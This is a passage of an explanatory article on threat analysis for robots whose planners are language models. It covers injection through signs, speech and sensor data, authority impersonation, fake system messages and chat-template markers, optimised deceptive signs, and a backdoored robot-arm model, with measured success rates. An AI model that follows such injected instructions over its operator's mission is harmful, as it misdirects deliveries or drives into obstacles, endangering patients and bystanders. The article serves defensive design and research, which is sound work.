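# Robots that take orders in natural language: threat analysis, prompt filtering and signed system prompts

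## How do words become movements in a robot, and where can a stranger's words get in?

A language-controlled robot takes orders in ordinary speech or writing. Its software includes a language model, a program that produces text from text and, in many robots, also from images or sound. The model acts as the robot's planner when it turns a request and the robot's observations into a sequence of actions. Earlier robots mostly followed fixed programs, and a new task required new code. With a language model as planner, a nurse or a warehouse worker describes the task and the model proposes the steps. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, traces the change to systems such as SayCan, which combined a language model's general knowledge with the physical abilities of a particular robot.

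The planner also takes in language other than its owner's orders, such as a label on a box, a voice in the corridor or a document on a server. Any of it can change the plan.

Robots of this kind are now on sale. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a home humanoid from the Californian company 1X, with a built-in language model and chores that start at "a simple verbal command". Early access costs $20,000, and 1X was still accepting pre-orders in autumn 2026, according to Market Business News in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. 1X says NEO can recognise when someone is addressing it, which is different from recognising who is entitled to give it orders. For complex tasks NEO does not know, 1X's *NEO* order page offers remote supervision by a company expert, so legitimate direction can also come from outside the house.

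The example below involves work like that of Moxi, a delivery robot from Diligent Robotics. Moxi carries supplies, lab samples and medications in over 25 hospital facilities in the United States, according to *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, an announcement by Diligent's new owner, Serve Robotics. Diligent began rolling out a second version in August 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Nurses at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, request a Moxi by phone call or secure text message. This interface is narrower than NEO's, and it does not show that a nurse or a passer-by could redirect a Moxi by talking to it.

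### One request, from microphone to motors

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a medicine package from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. She can type the request or speak it, in which case a transcription program turns her speech into text. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, used the speech recogniser Whisper for this step in a simulated robot. The text then moves to the next stage with no record of who produced it, unless the designers have added a login or speaker recognition.

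The next stage is prompt assembly. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models a ground robot whose planning software runs on a nearby server and whose language model belongs to an outside cloud provider. On the server, a program called the prompt builder collects the nurse's task, a description of the scene, the record of the work so far and the operator's standing instructions. Another program sends all of this to the language model and receives the plan.

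*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lists the exact contents of such a bundle for a robot that had to find a red can in a room. At each step, the prompt held an image from the front camera, a map drawn from the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), the human instruction, and the previous commands with their results. The planner replied in JSON, a structured text format that programs can parse, and attached a justification to each command so that a person could check its reasoning later.

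Other software then translates the reply into permitted actions. Zhang and colleagues allowed three: Move, with a distance in millimetres; Turn, with an angle between −180 and 180 degrees; and Stop. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues describe, an orchestrator matches the plan against a library of skills and tools, then sends commands to the robot over a wireless link. A short list of commands keeps out malformed or impossible motions, but it does little to control what the permitted motions are used for, since a robot that can only drive, turn and stop can still drive to the wrong room.

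The low-level controller works in speeds. A robot with two driven wheels of radius *r*, set a distance *L* apart, moves forward at speed *v* while turning left at rate *ω* when its left wheel rotates at (*v* − *ωL*/2)/*r* and its right wheel at (*v* + *ωL*/2)/*r*. The motors follow those two figures, which contain no reference to a nurse, a package or a station. Nothing at this level distinguishes a trip to Station 101 from a trip to any other room, so an earlier stage has to catch a wrong destination.

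After the robot moves, its sensors report the new situation and the cycle starts again with a new prompt. That prompt includes a record of earlier steps, so an error at one step can become part of the input to the next.

### ROS 2 and its topics

In many robots, the programs along this path exchange data through ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS 2 is middleware, software that passes messages between programs. Its twelfth release, Lyrical Luth, came out in May 2026 with support until May 2031, according to the ROS 2 Release Team's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*. Each program is a node, and nodes send messages over named channels called topics. The tutorial *Understanding topics*, in the ROS 2 documentation, uses a topic named cmd_vel, which carries a forward speed and a turning rate, the *v* and *ω* of the previous paragraphs. Any number of nodes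 can publish or subscribe to a topic.

Dorzhiev built the whole path out of such topics. The robot's camera photographs an object, and a character-recognition program extracts any text on it and publishes that text on a topic named /object_label. Transcribed speech goes out on the same topic, so printed text and spoken sentences reach the language model as the same type of message. The model returns an action label, such as a move to one of two zones, and a fixed rule converts that label into a velocity on /cmd_vel.

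ROS 2 was designed to make such substitutions easy. *Topics*, a page in the ROS 2 documentation, describes the system as anonymous, meaning that a subscriber does not generally know which node sent a message, though it can find out. Engineers can therefore swap one camera program for another without changing the rest of the robot. The system also enforces data types, so a text field always contains text, but it does not automatically check what the text means.

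ROS 2 can authenticate nodes, encrypt their messages and restrict who may publish what. These features are off by default, according to *ROS 2 Security*, in the same documentation, and Dorzhiev thinks robots still usually run without them. On an unprotected network, an intruder can bypass the language model and move the robot directly by publishing a false message on /cmd_vel. The security features prevent this if they are turned on and configured properly. They don't keep out text from a sign on the wall, because the program that extracts text from camera images is a legitimate node with valid credentials, and it will publish whatever text someone has taped up in front of the lens.

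### The system prompt and the single sequence of tokens

The operator's standing instructions reach the model as a system prompt, text the maker or operator places before all other input to set the model's task and limits. Zhang and colleagues divide theirs into six parts: the model's role, its task, the inputs it will receive, the format of its replies, the permitted control commands, and a security prefix with instructions for handling suspect input. In Nagaraja and colleagues' architecture, a data store on the server holds system prompts, worked examples and safety rules, and the prompt builder fetches the system prompts from there.

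Everything else goes into what programmers call the user prompt. The name is slightly misleading in robotics because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the robot itself is the user of the cloud service that hosts the model. The nurse's instruction and the camera's picture therefore arrive together in the same prompt.

None of these parts reaches the model as a separate document. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words with a number for each, and joins them into one sequence: the system prompt, then the request, then any text from the camera. Many models that accept images convert them into further entries in the same sequence. Write *s* for the tokens of the system prompt, *u* for those of the nurse's request and *c* for those of the camera text. The model computes

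P(next token | *s*, *u*, *c*),

a probability for every token that could come next, then selects one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the plan is complete. All three parts stand on the same side of the bar. Special marker tokens show where the system prompt ends and the user's part begins, and developers train models to give the system part more weight. That weight is a learned tendency, however, and it can vary with the wording of the rest.

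If a conventional robot program reads a room number from a sign, it stores the number in a variable, and barring a bug, no value of that variable can rewrite the program. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) observe in *AuthGuard-R* that a single prompt may contain a mission from the operator, text from the camera and an explanation the model wrote earlier.

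The system prompt can also contain text that the operator did not write. In one of Dorzhiev's set-ups, one node summarises the LiDAR readings in words and another inserts the summary into the system prompt as the robot's current state. This summary changes with every scan, and no operator has approved it, even if the stored part of the prompt is digitally signed.

### Injection, impersonation and jailbreaking

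Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. In direct injection, someone types or speaks the instructions to the model as a request. Nagaraja and colleagues locate this entry point at the user interface, where hostile instructions arrive in the same free-form text as ordinary tasks. In indirect injection, the instructions are in material the model processes as it works. For a robot, that material includes signs and labels, web pages, stored memories and messages from other software agents. Some cloud models also call outside tools while composing an answer, and text from those tools can reach the model without first passing through the robot's own server.

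Multimodal injection arrives through images, sound or other sensor data. The term describes the channel, so it overlaps with direct and indirect injection. A hostile notice on a wall, for example, is both indirect and multimodal. Speech is harder to classify. Dorzhiev counts speech that a microphone picks up from the surroundings as indirect, but a stranger who walks up to the robot and gives it an order is injecting directly through the same microphone. Dorzhiev also uses "prompt injection" broadly, for any manipulated input that ends up in the prompt, and calls false sensor readings "context poisoning". These readings may contain no instructions.

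Authority impersonation is a false claim to be someone entitled to give or change orders. It is defined by what a message says and can arrive through any channel. Dorzhiev's attack messages include one category that claims an administrator's authority and another that presents a change of destination as a routine correction from a supervisor. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a wider failure they call provenance confusion, in which the robot's software treats text from the surroundings, ordinary speech or the model's own output as an authenticated change to the mission. This can happen without an impostor, for example when the software treats a notice meant only for human visitors as such a change.

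Jailbreaking means getting a model to grant a request that its makers trained it to refuse, whereas prompt injection concerns whose instructions the model follows. A robot's rightful owner can jailbreak it without any third party, and an injected instruction can be one that no safety training would flag. The two can overlap, since a sign could carry text that tries to unlock a forbidden action. The research literature does not separate them consistently. Huang and colleagues treat them as separate types of attack but also list jailbreaking among the goals of injection. The distinction matters for defence because a model that reliably refuses to harm people may still follow an injected order to make a delivery to a different room.

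Huang and colleagues note that an attack on a robot must produce commands the machine can execute, whereas a chatbot jailbreak succeeds once the forbidden text appears. Many jailbreaks fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. Redirecting a delivery easily meets this requirement because the other rooms are already on the robot's map.

### A package for Station 101

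Chepuri and Srivastava give an invented example that fits these definitions well. An authorised operator tells a hospital robot to carry one medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, exchange the package for another or deliver it to a different station.

On the way, the camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages now go to Station 103. The text enters the prompt, and the planner treats it as a change to the mission and plans a new route to Station 103. The route involves no collision, excess speed or dangerous handling, so a monitor that checks only for those hazards may approve every action.

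The notice may be genuine, in which case a robot that ignores it brings medicine to a closed station, where there may be nobody to receive it. It may be outdated, left up after Station 101 reopened, in which case a robot that follows it takes the medicine away from the nurses who asked for it. Or someone may have posted it to divert packages. The planner gets the same words from the camera in each case, and the notice names no author. A supervisor's name would not show who wrote it, because the name would also be text on the wall.

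## What must a threat analysis of such a robot cover?

A notice taped to a corridor wall can redirect a robot's medicine delivery, but a hospital that guards only against notices will miss other attacks. Threat modelling is a method of searching for all such attacks before the system is built. An analyst draws a diagram of the system, marks each place where it receives data from people or machines outside the owner's control, and works through a fixed list of what could go wrong at each one.

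Nagaraja and colleagues published such an analysis in April 2026 for the ground robot described earlier, whose planning software runs on a nearby server and whose language model runs in the cloud. They believe it is the first analysis to trace ordinary computer intrusion, sensor deception and manipulation through language across one complete robot.

### Objectives and adversaries

Computer security traditionally has three objectives: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody changes data without permission) and availability (the system keeps working). Nagaraja and colleagues add safety and put it first, defining it as physical behaviour consistent with the limits of the mission and the conditions around the robot. Under that definition, a robot that goes to the wrong nurse station has failed on safety even if it hits nothing on the way.

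They treat the language model as an "untrusted advisor", meaning that the analyst never assumes its plans are safe or correct, even when nobody has attacked it. They then describe six classes of adversary by what each can do:

- Someone close to the network can read, alter or replay the traffic between the robot, the server and the cloud.
- An outside service, such as a map provider, can return false or hostile content.
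- A camera outside the owner's control can supply misleading pictures, and so can a scene that someone has arranged in front of the robot's own camera.
- A user can submit hostile instructions, perhaps without knowing it, for example by uploading a file that contains them.
- Someone with long physical access to the robot can insert hardware between the camera and the computer and alter the pictures before any software receives them.
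- The cloud model can return an unsafe plan, through its own error or under the influence of any of the others.

These adversaries can combine their abilities, but none starts with administrator access. Nagaraja and colleagues leave out attackers with the resources of a state.

### Six crossings and the STRIDE list

The drawing is a data flow diagram, which shows who or what exchanges data with the system, which programs process the data, where the system stores it and which paths it takes. Nagaraja and colleagues place five entities outside the system: the user, the physical surroundings, a fixed external camera, an outside information service and the cloud model. The system itself contains five programs on the server, three data stores and the robot.

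Next they draw trust boundaries, the points where data pass from an untrusted part of the system to a trusted one. One boundary encloses the server and the other the robot, and data cross them at six places in all. The boundary around the robot matters most for safety because commands that cross it become movement.

| Crossing | What passes | Some of the threats there |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Tasks in, status reports out | Stolen login; direct prompt injection; a false status report that hides unsafe behaviour |
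| Server and cloud model | The assembled prompt out, the plan back | Mission data kept by the provider; a substituted plan; a correctly formatted but unsafe plan |
| External camera and server | Video in | A substituted camera; text in the picture that the model follows |
| Outside service and server, or outside service and cloud model | Maps, weather, reference documents | False data; instructions hidden in a reply; mission data leaked through a request |
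| Server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | An old command replayed; a jammed radio link; a false report of success |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Deceptive signs; false satellite positions; phantom obstacles in the LiDAR data |

At each crossing the analyst applies STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

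- **Spoofing** is pretending to be another person or machine, as when someone logs in with a nurse's stolen password.
- **Tampering** is unauthorised alteration, such as changing a station number on its way to the server.
- **Repudiation** is the ability to deny an action because no reliable record exists.
- **Information disclosure** lets an outsider learn, for instance, when and where medicines move.
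- **Denial of service** stops legitimate use.
- **Elevation of privilege** gives someone more rights than the owner granted.

Not every STRIDE threat applies to every element. Spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party; tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow; and all six threats apply to a program. For the external camera, this gives eleven questions: two about the camera, three about the video stream and six about the program that interprets it.

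The checklist predates language models, and prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into it. Nagaraja and colleagues file it mainly under tampering, but an attacker can inject text through a sign without altering any data. The camera accurately captures a real notice, and the server receives the picture intact. Authority impersonation sounds like spoofing, but the spoofing their paper describes at the user interface involves stolen passwords and hijacked sessions, and a stranger who claims to be the supervisor needs neither. An analyst who takes the six categories literally could check every crossing and overlook both attacks.

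Repudiation is a threat at all six crossings because no component in the modelled system keeps signed, tamper-evident logs. The cloud provider offers no proof of which answer its model gave, and the external camera does not sign or timestamp its frames. After a misdelivery, the hospital could not establish whether the wrong destination came from a nurse, a notice, the model or an intruder on the network.

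### Three catalogues, all revised since the study

STRIDE's categories are general, so analysts turn to catalogues for specific attacks. Nagaraja and colleagues needed three because no single one covers the whole robot. The first, ATT&CK, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists techniques that intruders use against ordinary networked computers. The second, MITRE's ATLAS, does the same for systems that contain AI. The third, from OWASP, a community of software security specialists, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models.

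Nagaraja and colleagues consulted ATT&CK in April 2026. MITRE's *Version History* lists version 18.1 as current until 27 April. That version has since been replaced twice, most recently by version 20 on 13 October. The section they used, on business networks, now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, including new ones that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. MITRE also maintains a separate section on industrial control systems, where computers operate physical equipment. Nagaraja and colleagues did not use it, but anyone analysing a factory robot probably should.

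Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a phase of research ending with the April updates added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Much of that work concerned language models and AI agents. A new filter separates emerging threats from mature ones, which helps an analyst decide what to examine first.

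Nagaraja and colleagues cite risks by their numbers in the 2025 OWASP list, which can mislead readers because the order has since changed. The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the current edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, on 3 August. Prompt injection is still first, but excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task requires, has risen from sixth to third. Improper output handling, the use of a model's answer without adequate checks, has dropped from fifth to tenth. SC Media reports that the fifth entry is now data and model poisoning, which Nagaraja and colleagues excluded from their analysis.

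For the first time, OWASP compared its members' votes with a record of incidents. According to the security company Invicti, the record contains 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. This is better evidence than opinion alone, but it covers language-model applications in general, and a robot's risks may rank differently. Improper output handling fell to tenth place, but in the modelled robot it lets an unsafe plan reach the motors unchecked, so the lower rank is no reason for a robot maker to give it less attention.

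### Three routes to an unsafe movement

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three attacks from entry to movement, because a list of threats at each crossing does not show how one threat leads to another. Each attack depends on a different gap in the architecture.

The shortest attack route begins with a hostile instruction at the user interface. The instruction passes because it is correctly formed and the interface does not check its purpose. It then enters the prompt alongside the operator's rules. If the model follows the instruction instead of those rules, it returns a plan that sends the robot into an obstacle or a restricted area. The orchestrator checks only that the plan is well formed, then sends the commands.

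The attack succeeds only if the interface accepts the instruction, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before the robot receives it. A designer can control the third condition most directly, because the interface has to accept free-form language and a model's preference for its operator's rules is a learned tendency. In the modelled system, that condition always holds because no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks what a plan means, so safety depends entirely on the model's training. Nagaraja and colleagues call this the absence of a "semantic firewall".

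The analysis is based on its own general reference design, not on inspection of commercial robots' software, so how widely the finding applies depends on how typical that design is. The evidence that such attacks work comes from earlier demonstrations, including RoboPAIR and BadRobot, in which researchers induced robots to carry out harmful actions. A robot with an independent check on its plans would not have this gap, but the analysis does show designers where to look for such a gap.

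In the second route, someone places text in view of the external camera. A vision program converts the picture into a description of the scene, and the text enters the prompt as part of that description. Nagaraja and colleagues call this cross-modal translation. A deceptive picture could make an older robot's vision software mistake one object for another, but in this robot it can replace the whole plan. A filter on the nurses' typed requests would not check this text.

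The third route is through the outside tools that a cloud model can call while writing a plan. A tool's reply contains a false statement that a safety rule no longer applies. The hospital's server has no record of the call, and no filter there can examine the reply.

All three routes pass from the cloud model back to the server and then to the robot before it moves. A check on the finished plan between the server and the robot would therefore cover every entry point, including those the analyst failed to find, whereas filters at the entry points have to cover each channel separately.

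An attack can also continue after the attacker stops sending input. If hostile text reaches the session memory or the stored rules, the prompt builder retrieves it again in later planning cycles.

### When every message is valid and the order is wrong

The threat in these routes is semantic. Every message is well formed and passes every network check, but the instruction it carries is unauthorised. Encryption cannot remove this threat. The package can still go to Station 103 when the login is genuine, the connection to the cloud is secure and the plan uses only skills the robot has.

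Two different checks are missing from the modelled orchestrator. One would confirm that speeds and positions lie within safe limits. The other would confirm that the mission authorises the action. For a proposed action *a*, a current physical situation *x* and a mission *m*, the robot should act only if

valid(*a*) and safe(*a*, *x*) and authorised(*a*, *m*).

The first condition is about format, the second about physical danger, and the third about permission. The diversion to Station 103 meets the first two conditions but not the third.

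The second condition needs the situation *x* because, as Huang and colleagues observe, an instruction to move forward may be harmless in open space but catastrophic near a ledge or a person. The third needs the mission *m* because a trip to Station 103 is correct if a nurse there ordered the package, but may be wrong otherwise. No list of forbidden commands can capture either condition.

A list of forbidden phrases is not a sufficient safeguard. Huang and colleagues cite research in which two ordinary phrasings of the same request led a robot to behave differently. If harmless changes of wording can alter a plan, checking the wording is a poor way to predict what the robot will do, and the planned action must be checked too. A gate, a program outside the language model that accepts or rejects each action, can do this if it holds a copy of the mission that cannot be changed through the other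 channels.

### The hospital robot, channel by channel

The table below applies the method to the robot carrying one medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101. It adds speech and other robots, which Nagaraja and colleagues did not analyse.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What it may legitimately change | Worst outcome | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | Staff with a login; anyone using a stolen password or an unattended terminal | Start, change or cancel deliveries within that person's rights | A controlled drug goes to a thief under a nurse's name | Login, plus a rule on who may order which delivery |
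| Speech | Anyone within earshot; a loudspeaker | Stop, wait or move aside | A stranger claims to be a supervisor and takes the package | Confirmation of any mission change through a logged-in channel |
| Signs and labels | Anyone who can enter the corridor | The route, within permitted areas; a query to staff | The package goes to Station 103 and a patient misses a dose | Comparison of the destination with the original order |
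| Sensor summaries | The summarising program; anyone who can alter the scene or disturb a sensor | Speed, route and stopping | The robot hits a person whom the summary omits | Comparison between sensors; a collision stop that does not use the language model |
| Memory | The robot's software, using material from every other channel | The record of progress on the current job | One false notice misdirects deliveries for weeks | A source and an expiry time for each entry |
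| Retrieved documents | Hospital editors; outside services the model consults | Facts such as opening hours | A false policy leads the planner to ignore a safety rule | Approved sources only; no power to change limits |
| Other robots | Any robot or fleet server with valid credentials | Right of way, lift use, warnings of blocked corridors | One hijacked robot redirects the whole fleet | Proof of the sender's identity; a fixed set of permitted messages |
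| Stored system prompt | Administrators at the maker and the hospital | Standing tasks and limits, after approval | Every delivery runs under altered rules | Proof of approval; a check for alteration and outdated versions |

Neither STRIDE nor the catalogues supply the third column. The hospital has to decide for itself what a sign or a voice may change. Until it does, the other columns have little use, because nobody can tell which changes are unauthorised. In this version, most channels can affect how the robot travels, but only a typed request from authorised staff can change what it carries or where it goes during a delivery.

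The restriction can delay the robot. If Station 101 really has closed, the robot cannot act on the notice and must stop to ask someone with a login, who may take a while to answer on a busy night. Allowing signs to change destinations would avoid this delay, but it would also let anyone who can print a sign redirect the robot.

Spoken commands to stop are harder to secure. For safety, a person in the robot's path must be able to halt it without proving who they are, but this reduces availability because a prankster can also hold up a medicine delivery. A hospital might let anyone stop the robot briefly and have it alert staff if the stops continue.

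Memory needs its own rule because it mixes material from the other rows. If the robot copies the text of a notice into its notes, that text should gain no authority from being in the robot's records. Applying this rule requires a provenance label, which records the channel through which information entered. Without one, the prompt builder cannot distinguish a stranger's sentence from a nurse's order when it retrieves them later.

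The analysis should also cover what the robot tells people. Nagaraja and colleagues note that an intruder who alters the robot's status reports can hide unsafe behaviour from its supervisor. People may also trust a robot too readily. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) describe an experiment in which a Pepper humanoid followed people into secure areas and persuaded every participant to plug in an unknown USB device. A hijacked delivery robot could similarly ask a nurse to open a locked door.

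### Gaps in the method, and a second model

An analyst who follows these steps learns where to look but not how often an attack would succeed. Nagaraja and colleagues assign no probabilities and leave tests on a physical robot for future work. A hospital with money for two protections therefore cannot use their list to decide which two to buy.

A crossing-by-crossing review also never directly examines the prompt builder, which combines the operator's rules and a stranger's words into one text. The prompt builder exchanges data only with other programs on the trusted server, so it is not at either end of any of the six crossings. Yet all three attack routes pass through the prompt it assembles or the model that processes it. An analyst can correct this by drawing another boundary around the prompt builder and treating all text from outside as untrusted until the robot acts.

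The study's stated scope leaves other gaps. It covers one robot, so it cannot show how a false message would spread through a fleet. It excludes poisoned training data and tampering with the model before delivery, since the owner of a cloud-connected robot controls neither. It analyses vision but not spoken commands, although Nagaraja and colleagues say the same method could cover them. Running the model on the robot itself would remove the threats to the prompt on its way to the cloud, but a misleading sign would be just as dangerous.

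Surve and colleagues cover several of these areas in an August 2025 study, which starts from known attacks on humanoids and similar machines. They screened 530 papers, kept 89, and sorted 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers. From the bottom up, the layers are physical hardware, sensing and perception, data processing, middleware such as ROS 2, decision-making, applications, and the social interface, where people and robots interact through speech, gesture and trust.

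Eleven of the 39 attacks belong to the decision-making layer, and some are a kind that Nagaraja and colleagues exclude. In one of these, researchers hid a backdoor in a model that controlled a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a particular everyday object came into view, then carried out the attacker's action. In another, a single malicious participant corrupted a model that many devices were training together. This is a risk for any fleet that learns from shared experience. Inspecting messages at the six crossings would not reveal either flaw in advance, because the flaw is already in the model.

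The seven-layer list also omits a threat, prompt injection. It includes inaudible voice commands and commands hidden in music, but a printed notice that a planner reads as an order has no obvious place in it. A hospital would need both analyses.

They also differ in how much time they leave for a defence. Surve and colleagues point out that a humanoid's control loops often run in under ten milliseconds, so a detector that takes seconds can only help explain a fall afterwards. A diverted delivery takes minutes, so a check on the destination can be much slower than a control loop and still prevent the harm, provided it finishes before the robot hands over the package.

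Unlike Nagaraja and colleagues, Surve and colleagues do attach numbers. They score the severity of each attack as

severity = likelihood × impact,

with both factors between 0 and 1. An impact of 0.4 means a loss of function, and 0.8 means danger to people or property. They then remove attacks that do not apply to a given robot and allow for its defences. Their overall scores for three humanoids, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, range from 39.9% to 79.5%, with a higher score indicating more mature security.

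These percentages are not chances of surviving an attack. The likelihoods come from vulnerability records, threat reports and expert judgement, and Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid when they wrote. Multiplying likelihood by impact can also hide important differences. An attack with a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8 scores 0.4, the same as one that is certain to happen but only stops the robot working, and a hospital would probably not treat the two as equal. For injected language, researchers still have to measure the likelihood on working systems, as the share of trials in which a planner follows the false notice or the stranger's voice.

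## How often do injected signs, speech and sensor data change what a robot does?

Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the channel and the form of the attack. Most come from simulated robots. The studies define success differently, so their figures can't be ranked against each other.

### Text on an object

In June 2026 Dorzhiev reported 1,500 attack trials on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot had to act on text printed on an object by driving to one of two zones. The attack text named the correct zone, followed by wording meant to divert the robot to the other one. An attack counted as successful if the robot drove to the wrong zone.

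Dorzhiev tested three variants of the attack. An open override tells the model outright to ignore its instructions. A false system message imitates a notice from the robot's own software. A false template imitates the markers that chat software puts between speakers' turns. Dorzhiev ran each variant 100 times on each of five models, with no filter. Without an attack, all five models chose the correct zone every time.

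| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Open override | False system message | False template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fifteen results average 83.5%, but twelve of them are exactly 0% or 100%, so hardly any are close to the average. A hospital would need the figures for the model it uses.

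Model size does not predict the results in the table. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the smallest model failed every test, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama completely resisted the open override. Dorzhiev tested only one or two models of each size, from different families and through two hosting services, so the table cannot isolate the effect of size, but it does show that choosing a larger model is not enough protection alone.

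Llama-3-8B and Qwen never obeyed the open override and always obeyed the two variants that rely on layout. Dorzhiev suspects that training taught these models to distrust particular words, which the layout attacks don't need, but did not test this. A supplier could truthfully report a 0% success rate for the best-known kind of attack even if another kind always succeeds against the same model.

The number of runs matters too. The false template worked on DeepSeek in all of the first five runs, but in only 61% of the full hundred. If each run has a 61% chance of success, five successes in a row will occur about 8% of the time (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). Fifteen of the hundred runs timed out and counted as failures. Among the 85 that finished, the success rate was 72%.

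Dorzhiev set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, so a model will usually repeat its first answer across a hundred runs of the same sentence. The 100% entries therefore show that a result is repeatable, but they are little evidence of how the model would respond to a different wording of the same attack.

The set-up also favours the attacker because the robot's legitimate order was printed on the object too, so the true and false instructions arrived in one message. The model had no separate order from an operator to compare them with. In the hospital example, the order and the notice arrive through different channels, which gives the model at least some basis for preferring the nurse's order.

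Dorzhiev tested camera input with only five computer-generated images, one of them blurred. A character-recognition program extracted the text, and the attack survived in all four images that contained one. The test did not involve finding a distant sign or reading one at an angle.

### Signs in front of a camera

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how signs in a scene affect the decisions of two models that accept images, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. They gave pictures directly to the models and set three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding what a car should do at a crossing with pedestrians on it, and picking out a particular police car for another drone. They then added a sign to each picture and counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

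A search program chose the wording and colours of the signs by trying candidates on the target model and keeping the sign that worked best across a set of pictures. The table gives results for pictures the search had not used, then for a test with a small real vehicle.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
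| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign give the baseline for judging the attack. InternVL gave the attacker's preferred driving answer in a third of cases without an attack, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points, and the error ranges with and without the sign overlap. For GPT-4o, the sign added about 80 points. Burbano and colleagues claim up to 95.5% for aerial tracking in their introduction, but the highest figure in their results is 92.5%.

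GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL when there was no injected sign, but more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues say GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it recognizes text better. If they are right, improvements that help a robot read the labels it needs will also help it read injected signs.

For the real vehicle, the researchers parked a second vehicle in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene through the vehicle's own camera in good and poor light. The model then decided from the photographs whether to drive forward. The figures therefore measure decisions to drive into an obstacle, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of hitting it in its written reasoning, but still decided to proceed because it took the sign as evidence that it was safe.

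One experiment followed a drone's choice of roof through to landing, though only in simulation. The drone approached two roofs, one clear and one covered with debris, and without a sign it landed on the clear one in every run. When the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle changed throughout the approach.

These rates are for an attacker who can query the same model in advance and knows the robot's system prompt. A less prepared attacker would probably do worse. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with effective wording in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. A sign with good colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time. The wording mattered more than the appearance, which is a reason to regard these signs as instructions rather than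 optical illusions.

A sign also has to work from viewpoints its maker did not foresee. When Burbano and colleagues tuned a separate sign to each picture, the success rate rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. Signs tuned to many pictures had a success rate of about 71% on both. An attacker can reuse such a sign without knowing exactly where the robot will be.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that the study passed review for a 2026 academic security conference. The study remains the best evidence on the corridor notice, although none of its tasks was a delivery.

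### Speech

A spoken attack must be transcribed before it reaches the planner, and transcription errors might spoil it. To test this, Dorzhiev turned the three attack texts into synthetic speech and transcribed them with the second-smallest version of Whisper, the speech recogniser described earlier. He then sent each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times.

A transcript's word error rate is the number of words wrongly added, dropped or replaced, divided by the number of words in the original. It was 16.7% for the open override, 40% for the false system message and 91.7% for the false template. The open override and the false system message each succeeded in all 30 runs. The false template succeeded in 29 of 30, and the one failure was a timeout.

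The transcription errors did little to stop the attack because they mostly affected its formatting. Whisper, the robot's speech recogniser, turned the imitation markers into ordinary words and commas, but it preserved the name of the wrong zone and the instruction to go there. Those were enough for the attack to work on DeepSeek.

The false template succeeded more often as speech than as text, where it worked in 61 of 100 runs. Timeouts explain some of that gap. The imitation markers may also have hindered the attack on this model, but one transcript is not enough to tell. An attack that depends on exact formatting could still fail when spoken, and a noisier transcript could lose the destination.

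Dorzhiev played the audio straight to the transcription program, so no microphone had to pick out a voice across a busy ward. All the spoken trials used one model. The result therefore shows that a hospital can't rely on poor transcription as a defence, but it doesn't show how often a passer-by could redirect a robot by talking to it.

### False range readings

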